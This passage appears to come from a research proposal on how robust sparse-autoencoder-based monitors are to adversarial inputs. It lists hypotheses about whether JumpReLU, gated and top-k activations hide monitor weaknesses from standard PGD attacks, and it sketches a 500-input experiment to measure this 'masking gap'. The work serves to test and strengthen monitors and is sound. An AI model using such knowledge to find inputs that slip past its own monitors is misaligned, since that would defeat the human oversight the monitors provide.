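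| The gap is larger for JumpReLU and gated SAEs than for ReLU | The jump hides weaknesses |
| The gap is larger for top-k alone | Competition between features hides weaknesses |
| The JumpReLU monitor needs larger changes than the ReLU monitor under every test | The threshold probably gives some real protection |

More than one of these could be true, since a threshold can protect a monitor at small budgets and hide its weaknesses at larger ones. The JumpReLU and gated results should be similar because the two functions are equivalent in the usual gated design. A large difference would suggest that training had set their thresholds differently.

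The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Every input in the masking gap is a demonstrated weakness that default PGD missed, so the only statistical uncertainty is about how common such inputs are. With 500 inputs, a gap of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point. It would be worth running the experiment twice, once with probes that read twenty features and once with probes that read all of them, because the second kind has many more jumps close to any given activation.
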